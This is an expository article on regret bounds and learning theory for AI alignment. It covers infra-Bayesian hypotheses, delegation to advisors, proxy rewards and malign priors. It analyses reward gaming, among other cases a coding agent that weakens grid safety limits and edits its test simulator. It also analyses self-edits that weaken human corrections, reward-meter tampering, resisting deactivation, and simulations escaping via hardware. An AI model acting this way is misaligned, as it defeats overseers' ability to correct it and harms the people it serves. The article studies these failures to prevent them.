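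Vinayak Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the 2026 paper, has asked when a learner needs to simulate the truth. In an online comment, he imagines an unknown rule that gives each network of points and lines a number. Under the first hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if the learner can choose which networks to ask about, it needs only one question. It can ask for the number of a network of 50 points that are all connected to each other, which is 50 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Pathak suggests that the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses rather than that of its individual members.

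Pathak is right that an agent can identify a hypothesis it can't simulate, but this isn't enough for low regret if the agent then has to use the hypothesis. For example, an agent rewarded for numbering large networks correctly still can't compute the answers after asking its one question, while a comparator with unlimited computing power can. Pathak acknowledges that his example may use a different definition of learning.

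*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sketches an agent that could use this possibility. Its hypotheses would have the form "the world behaves like this program", and some of the programs could be too slow for the agent to run in full. The agent would learn more about what those programs do by running other programs. If the world is computable, one of these hypotheses can be exactly right. But no computer can answer every question about what programs do, so the agent's beliefs about computation would still be nonrealizable.

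### Paying for the distance from the truth

An agnostic regret bound lets the agent's loss depend on how wrong its best hypothesis is. Let d(μ, H) be the distance between the true environment μ and the nearest member of the hypothesis class H. The bound has the form

total regret in μ over T steps ≤ f(T) + c × T × d(μ, H)

Here f is sublinear and c is a constant. If the hypothesis class contains the real world, the distance is zero and the bound is an ordinary regret bound. Otherwise, the second term grows in proportion to the horizon.

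Suppose f(T) is √T, c is 1 and the distance is 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of 200 over 10,000 steps, or 0.02 per step. Over a million steps it allows 0.011 per step, and over 100 million steps 0.0101. The allowed loss per step approaches 0.01 but never reaches it. In the earlier example, where an injury halves the delivery robot's utility, a regret of 0.01 is compatible with a 2% chance of injury, and more experience would not lower that limit.

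An agent can really lose this much. Suppose it plays one of two slot machines each day. The left machine always pays 0.6, while the right one pays 0.67 on Sundays and 0.5 on other days. If all the agent's hypotheses have constant odds, it settles on the left machine and loses 0.07 every Sunday, an average of 0.01 a day, forever. Its nearest hypothesis is off only on the right machine's Sunday payout, by 0.17, which averages about 0.024 a day.

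The constant c may also be large, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long route.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most results of this kind concern agents that estimate the value of their actions without modelling the environment. The results also typically require a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside some region. Suppose the delivery robot's map is perfect except that it shows one dangerous lift as safe. The map's distance from the real world at the worst state is close to the maximum, so a bound based on that distance guarantees almost nothing. Averaging over states makes the distance tiny, but a robot that trusts the map could still lose everything on its first ride.

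Agnostic learning is often much harder than realizable learning. Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning it usually requires an impractical amount of data, even with unlimited computing power. A Bayes-optimal agent has low ordinary regret over long horizons in a learnable class, but as far as Kosoy can tell, this doesn't carry over to agnostic regret.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

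Kosoy's 2018 agenda proposes changing what a hypothesis is. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. In the infra-Bayesian theory she later developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. It might describe how the lift behaves without predicting what the people waiting for it will do. Such a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the true environment only has to belong to one of the sets in the class.

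Because the agent has no probabilities for the features left open, it judges each policy by its worst case over the set. People sometimes choose in a similar way. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 for drawing red more highly if the draw is from the first urn, and the same goes for black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because if red is less likely than one half, black is more likely. An interval of probabilities can explain them. If the chance of red can be anywhere between 40% and 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn.

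*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses this example to introduce credal sets. A credal set is a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members.

In 2018 Kosoy defined learnability for hypotheses of this kind. Let each hypothesis in the class H be a set Φ of environments, and let EU_μ^π(γ) be the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every Φ in H

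lim_{γ→1} [ max_π min_{μ∈Φ} EU_μ^π(γ) − min_{μ∈Φ} EU_μ^{π_γ}(γ) ] = 0

The first term in the brackets is the comparator, the highest utility that any policy can guarantee across all of Φ. The second is the utility that the agent guarantees across Φ. Their difference is the agent's infra-Bayesian regret. If every Φ contains just one environment, this is the ordinary definition of learnability.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives between 0.3 and 0.9, and the hypothesis does not specify what determines the reward within that range. The safe action guarantees 0.5 and the risky one only 0.3, so the comparator is 0.5 per step. An agent that always takes the safe action has zero infra-Bayesian regret. But if the risky action always gives 0.9, the agent's ordinary regret is 0.4 per step over any horizon.

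In exchange for this possible loss, the designer gets a guarantee that the agent will receive 0.5 per step, whatever makes the risky payoff vary. The payoff could depend on the weather, the agent's earlier choices or an opponent who has read the agent's program. However, the guarantee does not make the agent look for opportunities that the hypothesis leaves open.

The designer can make the agent look for some of them by adding more specific hypotheses. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the risky action always yields at least 0.8, an agent with low regret must get about 0.8 per step whenever this is true, so it has to try the risky action. If the action yields only 0.3, the agent loses 0.2 but can rule out the new hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret for all of them gets, on average, at least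 roughly the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

If every hypothesis in the class is vague, a regret bound requires very little of the agent. When a hypothesis allows an environment where all rewards are 0, its comparator is 0 and every policy has zero regret under it. The designer therefore has to check what utility the comparator guarantees, just as she does when she treats a danger as a matter of chance.

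The worst-case comparator also gives the agent no reason to preserve people's goodwill. Suppose the hypothesis specifies only that people step aside for the delivery robot between 50% and 90% of the time, because the rate may depend on how the robot has treated them. The comparator is based on the worst case, 50%. If the robot is so rude that the rate falls permanently from 90% to 50%, it loses something valuable but incurs no infra-Bayesian regret for the loss.

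### Smaller models and other guarantees

A hypothesis that leaves details open can give an agent a small model of a large world. Kosoy suggested dividing the world's states into finitely many cells and letting an imaginary opponent choose the exact state within a cell after each move. The delivery robot could then plan with a map of one-metre squares. The map doesn't have to predict where in a square the robot will end up, as long as its predictions about the next square hold for every position in the current one.

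In 2018 Kosoy also considered "fuzzy" hypotheses, which include environments to a degree. A function φ gives each environment a number between 0 and 1, and a policy's score is

min_μ [ EU_μ^π + 1 − φ(μ) ]

An environment with φ(μ) = 1 counts in full, while one with φ(μ) = 0 has no effect on the score because utility is never above 1.

The choice of φ determines what the agent guarantees. If φ(μ) is the utility that a baseline policy would get in μ, an agent with zero regret does at least as well as the baseline in every environment. If φ falls steadily as environments get further from an ordinary hypothesis, low regret becomes a kind of agnostic guarantee, because the agent is allowed to get less utility where the hypothesis is less accurate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses this kind of construction to express agnostic regret in infra-Bayesian terms.

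Hypotheses that leave some things unspecified might also help with delegation. Kosoy's 2019 theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. In 2018 she had suggested that a hypothesis could instead leave any differences in effect unspecified.

### Bounds for bandits and short episodes

The first of these bounds are for bandits. In Kosoy's 2024 thesis, each action has its own credal set of outcome distributions. The agent knows a class of hypotheses about these sets but not which one is true. In every round, the agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that action's set.

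In one example, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably. It may depend on the weather, the films on show or the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The comparator is the best fixed timing for the worst possible split.

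Kosoy proves that total regret over N days is at most of order √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the bound on average regret falls to 0.01 per day after 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Ordinary stochastic bandit theory doesn't apply to this city because the drivers' behaviour changes from day to day. Adversarial bandit theory allows such changes, but when there are infinitely many possible timings, it requires the reward to depend on the timing in a regular way. That may not hold here, because drivers might abruptly change their route when a red light exceeds a certain length.

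Appel and Kosoy's general theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning. It treats a policy for a whole episode as one action and the resulting sequence of states as its outcome. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of order H × √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound was of order H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). With 20 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller after about 13,000 episodes and about 6.5 times smaller after a billion.

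Such a bound would be impossible under a stricter comparison, with the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem showing that regret against that policy can grow exponentially with episode length. Comparing the agent with the guaranteed value avoids this. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

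Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem, which they call "robust" instead of "imprecise". In this case, actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a known linear function of both. Unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen. It scores each action by its worst outcome, giving less weight to outcomes far from the ellipsoid, and repeats the action with the highest score. While the average outcome stays close to the ellipsoid, the average reward stays close to or above the guaranteed level. Once the outcomes provide enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, the learner enlarges it and chooses again. This happens only about log T times in T rounds. The learner may never discover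 everything the adversary could do, but it loses nothing from options the adversary never uses.

The algorithm's regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than √T. A simpler version, which plays each chosen action for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this change reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

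Small changes to this problem make it intractable. If the set of possible outcomes is a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), finding the best action is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is computationally hard.

Kosoy applied a similar idea to prediction in 2025, under the name "ambiguous online learning". The learner can give several answers at once. Its prediction counts as right if one of the answers is correct and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. Suppose the true hypothesis allows only rain or snow tomorrow. A forecaster who predicts "rain or snow" is right whichever comes, but one who adds "or sunshine" is wrong.

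None of these results covers an agent that acts in a single unbroken run where its actions have lasting consequences. Kosoy's thesis leaves reinforcement learning to future work, and Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning bound applies to separate episodes. An agent that can permanently damage its surroundings needs a bound that also accounts for traps.

### Agents that change how they learn

These theorems allow the environment to change unpredictably, but they assume the learner keeps running the same algorithm. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that regret guarantees can stop holding when an agent edits its own program. The guarantees assume a specified update rule and hypothesis class, and the agent might change either. For example, it could delete the hypotheses that a correction would support, or change its update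 rule so that corrections have less effect.

Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each edit reduces the weight of corrections by 10%. After 50 edits, corrections have about 0.5% of their original weight, but the agent may still be improving at its task and passing familiar tests. Wang and colleagues report a small simulation in which visible competence hardly changes while corrections lose much of their effect. If corrections tend to reduce the agent's reward, optimisation can favour edits that weaken them, even if the agent isn't hostile.

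Wang and colleagues call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new information from humans after any sequence of edits it is allowed to make. They want designers to require this as well as good current behaviour, and to test how strongly a batch of corrections still affects the agent.

Their argument applies to bounds proved only for the original update rule. A policy covers everything the agent will ever do, including any edits to its own program, so a bound proved for the whole policy would still hold after those edits. But proving such a bound requires a model in which actions can change the agent's program, and standard reinforcement learning doesn't include such actions.

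In 2018, Kosoy suggested a way to model events that destroy the agent or change its program. The model treats such an event as a move into an inescapable state, where the reward reflects the expected utility of the world continuing without the original agent. A harmful self-modification is then a trap. The agent can't safely learn about it by experience, because the original agent won't be there to use the lesson. Kosoy would have the agent begin by only proposing changes, explaining why they are safe and useful, and let its advisor decide.

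A designer who treats harmful edits as traps won't always get a teachable agent. Suppose an edit raises an agent's reward from 0.90 to 0.95 per step but makes it ignore all later corrections. If people's aims soon change, the edited agent will earn nothing from then on, while the unedited one will adapt and keep earning 0.90. With a 10% chance of such a change, the edit has a long-run value of about 0.855 per step, which is less than 0.90, so it is a trap. With a 1% chance, its value is about 0.94, so the best policy makes the edit. An agent that refuses the edit to stay teachable then has a regret of about 0.04 per step, which violates a regret bound of 0.01.

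## Whose utility the regret is measured in

Most of the examples so far assume that the utility function expresses what people want, but the definition of regret doesn't require this. For any policy, such as driving the delivery robot in circles, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to following exactly that policy and 0 to any departure from it. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the policy is then optimal whatever the agent believes about the world. Low regret is a safety property only when it is measured with the right utility function, because an agent with almost no regret under a wrong one reliably does the wrong thing.

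### Less regret and worse results

Suppose a company wants parcels to reach their recipients, but rewards the delivery robot for each parcel it scans as delivered. The scans are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true utility. The robot has three options.

| What the robot does | Scans per step | Parcels received per step | Regret on scans | Regret on parcels received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands each parcel to its recipient | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
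| Leaves parcels outside doors, where a third of them disappear | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Scans parcels and leaves them in a storeroom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each reduction in proxy regret increases the regret on the true utility. If the designer proves a bound of 0.01 on proxy regret, the robot must use the storeroom at least 90% of the time, and its true regret is at least 0.74. A better learning algorithm would only get the robot to the storeroom sooner.

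A proxy is safe to optimise if it is nearly right for every policy. If the proxy utility of every policy is within d of its true utility, the true regret is at most the proxy regret plus 2d, because the proxy can overestimate the utility of the agent's policy by up to d and underestimate that of the best policy by up to d. With d = 0.01 and a proxy regret of 0.01, the true regret is at most 0.03. In the table, the proxy is exactly right for handing parcels over but wrong by 1 for the storeroom, so a designer who tested it only on ordinary deliveries would find no error.

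Even a small error in the reward can lead to poor performance on the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that reward functions often mix people's ends with their means, and gives a simple example in which slightly confusing the two has this effect. The delivery robot could fail in the same way if a designer added a reward of 0.01 for each step at the charger, because a charged robot delivers more. If a delivery earns 1 but takes 200 steps, the robot can earn 2 by spending those steps at the charger, so it never leaves.

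### How much a safe proxy has to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designers' preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so its proxy regret is zero. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

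An outcome is defined as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The lower baseline is the value achieved by a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

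Their main theorem says that an agent can stay above the threshold on average only if the proxy contains at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The number q is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward.

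In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues consider, safe outcomes are worth 1, unsafe outcomes are worth 0, and q is the share of outcomes that are safe. If q is 0.001 and V is 0.5, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes. The requirement grows because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to pick out a safe one for each of many contingencies.

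Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that edited the code at random would be unlikely to get its changes accepted. They suggest that specifying one acceptable future for such a system might take terabytes, and that a full plan might need millions or billions of them.

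The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem lets all outcomes within a known group have the same value, but still assumes that the values of different groups are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development is stronger than what they prove. They also acknowledge that a trained system with fixed parameters doesn't explicitly optimise a reward once people are using it.

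Another of their theorems concerns agents with limited capabilities. It shows that some proxy improves on the best uninformed policy, no matter how few bits the designers can convey, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour and some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. A regret bound can't keep the agent close to uninformed behaviour, because it only sets a maximum on proxy regret, which an agent can always meet by optimising the proxy harder.

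Marklund and colleagues also suggest that agents should keep learning about people's preferences while they act, instead of receiving a fixed reward function at the start. Kosoy's work on delegation includes a formal version of this.

### Learning from an advisor who knows the reward

The designer can prove a regret bound for a utility that the agent never observes, because the agent doesn't have to calculate its own regret. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each hypothesis describes an environment and a reward function together. The advisor knows both, and the agent learns about them by delegating to the advisor and observing what it does. The agent's regret is the shortfall in the advisor's utility.

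For example, one of two buttons helps a patient, and the agent never finds out whether a press has helped. The advisor presses the right button 80% of the time. The agent starts with even odds and delegates until the advisor has pressed one button five more times than the other, which takes about eight delegations on average. The odds that the button the advisor pressed more is the right one are then 4⁵ (1,024) to 1. If the agent presses it from then on, its expected regret over a long run is about 0.001 per step, although it has never seen a reward. If the advisor pressed the wrong button 80% of the time, the agent would be just as confident in the wrong button.

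The theorem assumes that the advisor's most likely action is optimal, which Kosoy later called "a rather strong assumption". The losses from the advisor's mistakes must also be small. A commenter on the original essay explains that the agent may delegate about t^(2/3) times over a horizon of t steps. Over a million steps, it may delegate about 10,000 times, so the average loss per delegation must be much less than a ten-thousandth of the attainable utility, which is 100 steps' worth of reward.

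Under this assumption, an agent that copies the advisor's most frequent action in each situation is optimal. It can be far more consistent than the advisor, but it only takes steps the advisor would usually take. An advisor who takes the right step 90% of the time completes a 20-step plan without a mistake only about 12% of the time, while the agent can complete it every time.

The assumption that the advisor's most likely move is optimal fails when the agent needs to know more than the advisor. Suppose a chess position has a surprising move that wins and a natural one that loses, and the advisor plays the natural move 60% of the time. An agent that makes this assumption will conclude that the advisor wants whatever the natural move achieves. This limits the agent to roughly the skill the advisor would have without occasional slips. Kosoy's later delegating agent can do much better than a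 merely sane advisor, but only because it knows the reward.

An advisor who never makes mistakes causes a different problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) notes that assuming an optimal expert makes the reward harder to identify. A perfect advisor reveals which action is best but not how much worse the others are. But if a caretaker takes the slower corridor 30% of the time and almost never drops a parcel, the robot can infer that dropping a parcel is the worse mistake.

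### When the information becomes corrupt

An agent that learns its utility from a signal or a person may be able to interfere with the source. Suppose the delivery robot can rewire its reward meter to show 1 forever. If its utility is the meter reading, rewiring is the best policy, and a robot that keeps delivering parcels has a regret of 0.2. If its utility is the number of parcels people receive, rewiring is a trap, because the robot permanently loses the information it needs to serve them.

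The robot can't safely find this out by trying, but it can learn from a caretaker who never rewires the meter. Kosoy's essay uses "corruption" to mean sabotaging the channel between advisor and agent, manipulating the advisor, or replacing the advisor. It assumes that the agent can avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the attainable utility.

The proof requires an advisor so averse to corruption that they behave as if the agent would do as much harm as possible once corruption occurred. If utility would otherwise be close to 1, such an advisor would refuse a shortcut that raised it by 0.01 but carried a 2% chance of corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strict, because by the time corruption occurs the agent may have learned enough to notice it and carry on without the advisor.

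An agent can also influence what it learns without breaking anything. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the company cares more about speed or quiet. It can ask the dispatcher, who will say speed, or the night porter, who will say quiet. The robot can achieve a utility of 0.9 if the goal is speed but only 0.5 if it is quiet. If it scores itself by whichever goal it hears about, it will ask the dispatcher. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that agents that learn a reward function while optimising it may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every relevant reward function.

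Measuring regret in a fixed utility removes the robot's incentive to choose the easier goal. If the company wants quiet, the robot gains nothing by hearing "speed" and loses utility if it acts on that answer. This works only if the designer's model treats the dispatcher's reply as evidence about what the company wants, not as what determines it.

### Rewards that no observation reveals

For finite MDPs with visible rewards, ruling out traps is enough to make low regret possible, but it isn't enough when rewards are hidden. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which the agent chooses between actions a and b at every step and sees the same observation whichever it chose. Under one of two hypotheses, a earns 1 and b earns 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped.

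The agent can change its action at any time, so there are no traps. But no observation distinguishes the two hypotheses, so the agent behaves the same way under both. As in the example with the fatal action, its regrets under the two hypotheses add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, however long the agent runs.

The designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's beliefs. If the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, a and b are worth one half each, so every policy is optimal and the regret is zero. As before, treating ignorance as chance changes only the comparator, which is no longer chosen with knowledge of which action earns the reward.

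A regret bound in the true reward requires some way to test that reward. Someone who donates to a malaria charity doesn't see the lives the money saves, but an investigator could check whether people survived. Nobody could investigate a being whose existence makes no observable difference. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* therefore considers rewards the agent can estimate with an experiment that eventually ends and gives the right answer on average. It proves a regret bound for finite MDPs without traps if the experiments' average length is limited.

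One of its examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It sees each ball's colour but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh some. Testing can also destroy what the agent is trying to produce. In another example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them triggers machinery that ruins them. The agent has to look often enough to learn how to make paperclips, then keep the shutter closed most of the time.

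*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues) studies a related setting in which the agent doesn't always observe its reward. For problems without states, learning theorists have classified how fast regret must grow under different kinds of feedback. With finitely many actions and outcomes, and ignoring logarithms, the best possible regret over T rounds is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the last three are 1,000, 10,000 and a million. Regret grows like T in the case of the two hypotheses that no observation can tell apart.

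An agent also can't observe what happens after its own destruction. For example, a bodyguard robot destroyed while blocking a bullet can't see whether the person it was protecting survives. The regret bound for hidden rewards doesn't cover this case, because destruction is usually a trap. According to the essay, a bound would plausibly hold if an advisor were added, but the essay doesn't prove one.

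### Correcting the reward later

Designers may notice that a reward function is wrong only after the agent has started to act on it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes this as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. The agent should have low regret on the correct reward over the whole game. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place can turn back after a correction, but if it breaks expensive equipment, a later correction can't undo the damage.

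A short calculation shows how much depends on reversibility. Suppose the agent knows its environment and acts on a wrong reward function for t steps before it receives the right one. If the environment has diameter D, the agent then needs at most D steps on average to reach the state the best policy would have been in at that point, and it can follow the best policy from there. So for every reward function between 0 and 1, its normalised regret is at most

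(1 − γ) × (t + D)

With a horizon of 100,000 steps, a correction after 1,000 steps and a diameter of 30, this is about 0.01. The designers don't need to know in advance which reward function they will settle on.

Now suppose the agent can enter the east or the west wing of a building but can't leave afterwards. If it enters the east wing before the correction, its regret is close to 1 under a reward function that gives reward only in the west wing. If it tosses a coin, its worst-case regret is still about one half. But if it waits at the entrance until the correction arrives, its regret is only about 0.01, whichever wing has the reward.

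Turner's method for encouraging this kind of caution, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking equipment reduces its ability to achieve many of them, so the agent avoids it even if nobody has listed it as a mistake. In Turner's experiments, the method led to cautious but effective behaviour even when the other goals were random. It worked in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

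Turner also formalises the problem as a game in which the human reveals the objective only after some time, and the AI maximises its average performance over the plausible objectives. An average gives less protection than a worst-case limit. Suppose there are 100 equally likely objectives, with performance measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and an irreversible action improves performance by 0.02 on 99 of them but loses everything on the last. The average gain is 0.0198 and the average loss is at most 0.01, so the AI takes the action. If the human then reveals the last objective, the AI can't undo the loss.

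The agent also has to let the designers correct it. Turner proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. If the designers have to switch the robot off to stop it from filling the storeroom, a policy with low regret on scans may prevent them. A regret bound helps only if regret is measured in the corrected reward and the model includes the correction.

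### Malign hypotheses

An agent with the right utility function can still cause a disaster if it has the wrong beliefs. Paul Christiano described how this could happen to an agent with a universal prior. Some simple universe might contain a civilisation that simulates the agent's experiences to influence its decisions. The hypothesis that the agent is in this simulation predicts the same observations as the true hypothesis until some critical moment. It then predicts excellent results from an action the simulators want, such as handing over control of a power grid.

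AIXI's prior favours short descriptions of the agent's own observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that scientists instead prefer simple laws for particles or fields, even though describing what appears on one person's retina in those terms would be extremely complicated. A simulation built around one agent's viewpoint could therefore have a shorter description than the real world as that agent sees it.

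A regret bound appears to rule out the attack. If handing over control ruins the real world, a bound that covers that world limits how likely the agent is to do so, whatever other hypotheses the prior contains. But the agent needs some way to meet the bound, because it can't distinguish the two hypotheses from what it observes before the critical moment.

Kosoy's answer is to have the agent delegate to an advisor. The action is safe under some hypotheses and unsafe under others, so the agent asks the advisor exactly when the difference matters. If the malign hypothesis implies that the advisor would sometimes hand over control, each refusal by the real advisor makes that hypothesis less probable, until the agent discards it.

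Kosoy cautions that this fails if the malign hypothesis is overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. If it is 1,000 times as probable, the true hypothesis starts at about 0.1%. An agent with a threshold of 1% discards the true hypothesis before the critical moment, so it sees no disagreement and hands over control without asking. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would prevent this, but would make the limit on the expected number of delegations about 100 times as high. Under a universal prior, a malign hypothesis whose description is 40 bits shorter is about a trillion times as probable, and protecting against that would take an impractical number of delegations.

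*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* claims only some protection against malign hypotheses. Its guarantee holds in the limit for any prior that includes the truth, but how quickly the agent approaches that limit depends on the prior. Kosoy left for future work how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior. The protection also requires the advisor to refuse the action a malign hypothesis recommends. If he doesn't understand what the action does and takes it, delegation confirms the hypothesis.

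The regret bound also doesn't cover harm that its model leaves out. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an agent that runs programs to help it plan and assumes that doing so has no side effects. The agent might simulate a malign agent that escapes from the simulation by exploiting the hardware. The calculation itself would then cause harm before the agent had chosen an action in the outside world.

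### The user's utility and the user's beliefs

In 2023 Kosoy proposed an alignment criterion that covers beliefs as well as utility. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. Let ζ be the user's prior over environments and EU_μ^π the user's expected utility in environment μ when the AI follows policy π. The criterion then requires that, for some small ε,

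E_{μ∼ζ}[EU_μ^π] ≥ max_{π′} E_{μ∼ζ}[EU_μ^{π′}] − ε

This is approximate Bayes-optimality rather than a regret bound, because the comparator is the best policy given the user's beliefs, chosen without knowledge of the true environment.

Kosoy justifies the criterion by arguing that a user who is deciding which AI to run can't expect to do better with any other. The AI only has to start from the user's beliefs, not more accurate ones, and it can then learn from evidence the user doesn't have. If a caretaker thinks the goods lift is probably sound, and the robot's sensors detect a crack in the cable, the robot should conclude what the caretaker would have concluded from the same reading.

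The user's beliefs matter most when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two buttons, A and B, is fatal, and the user is 90% confident that A is safe. An AI that shares this belief presses A, which gives the user an expected utility of 0.9. An AI that is equally confident that B is safe presses B, which the user expects to yield 0.1. Both AIs have the right utility function and are Bayes-optimal for their own priors, but neither has low regret in both environments.

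The loss from wrong beliefs has the same form as the loss from a wrong proxy. If replacing the user's beliefs with the AI's changes the expected utility of every policy by at most d, an AI that is optimal under its own beliefs falls at most 2d short of the best policy under the user's beliefs. If the AI gives a malign hypothesis a weight of one half and the user gives it almost none, d can be so large that this guarantee is worthless.

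Where a uniform regret bound is possible, it implies the criterion. Suppose the AI's regret, measured in the user's utility, is at most ε in every environment the user considers possible. Its Bayesian regret under the user's prior is then also at most ε, so no other policy can beat it by more than ε under the user's beliefs. No such bound is possible with the two buttons, but the criterion still determines which one the AI should press.

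Kosoy's earlier essay combines the two requirements in another way. Its advisor has beliefs about the environment but doesn't know it. The agent initially knows neither these beliefs nor the reward. If it considers the advisor's beliefs well calibrated, it gradually learns to do as well as a Bayes-optimal agent that knows both, which means matching the best policy given the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy calls this arguably the best anyone can expect.

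*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also sketches how an AI could meet the criterion without such a capable advisor. In this proposal, called Physicalist Superimitation, the AI treats the user as a program, infers the utility function that program pursues, and pursues it more effectively than the user does. The proposal penalizes complex utility functions to rule out the one that simply rewards whatever the user does. That function takes about as many bits to describe as the user's exact behaviour, while "get the parcels delivered" takes far fewer.

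Inferring utility from a user has a limit much like that of the earlier advisor. The AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only from a user who already pursues it perfectly, and it couldn't improve on such a user. With any other user, errors in the inferred utility could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on inferring utility more accurately, such as faster computers or the ability to run calculations that the user can't.

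To align beliefs, Kosoy would stop the AI from treating its own viewpoint as special when it judges which hypotheses are simple. She conjectures that two agents of this kind would reach similar conclusions if they lived in the same universe, started with similar priors and shared most of their evidence. A simulation that closely tracked the AI would also have to simulate the user, so the AI and the user should find it about equally plausible that they live in one. The conjecture is informal, and it isn't clear that people are agents of this kind.

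Kosoy also wants guarantees in each environment, and the criterion doesn't replace them. It compares the AI only with other policies that start from the user's beliefs, so it can't show whether the AI would learn human values in a practical time. If every possible AI would need 190 years of answers to learn what the user wants, an AI that takes 190 years can still satisfy the criterion.
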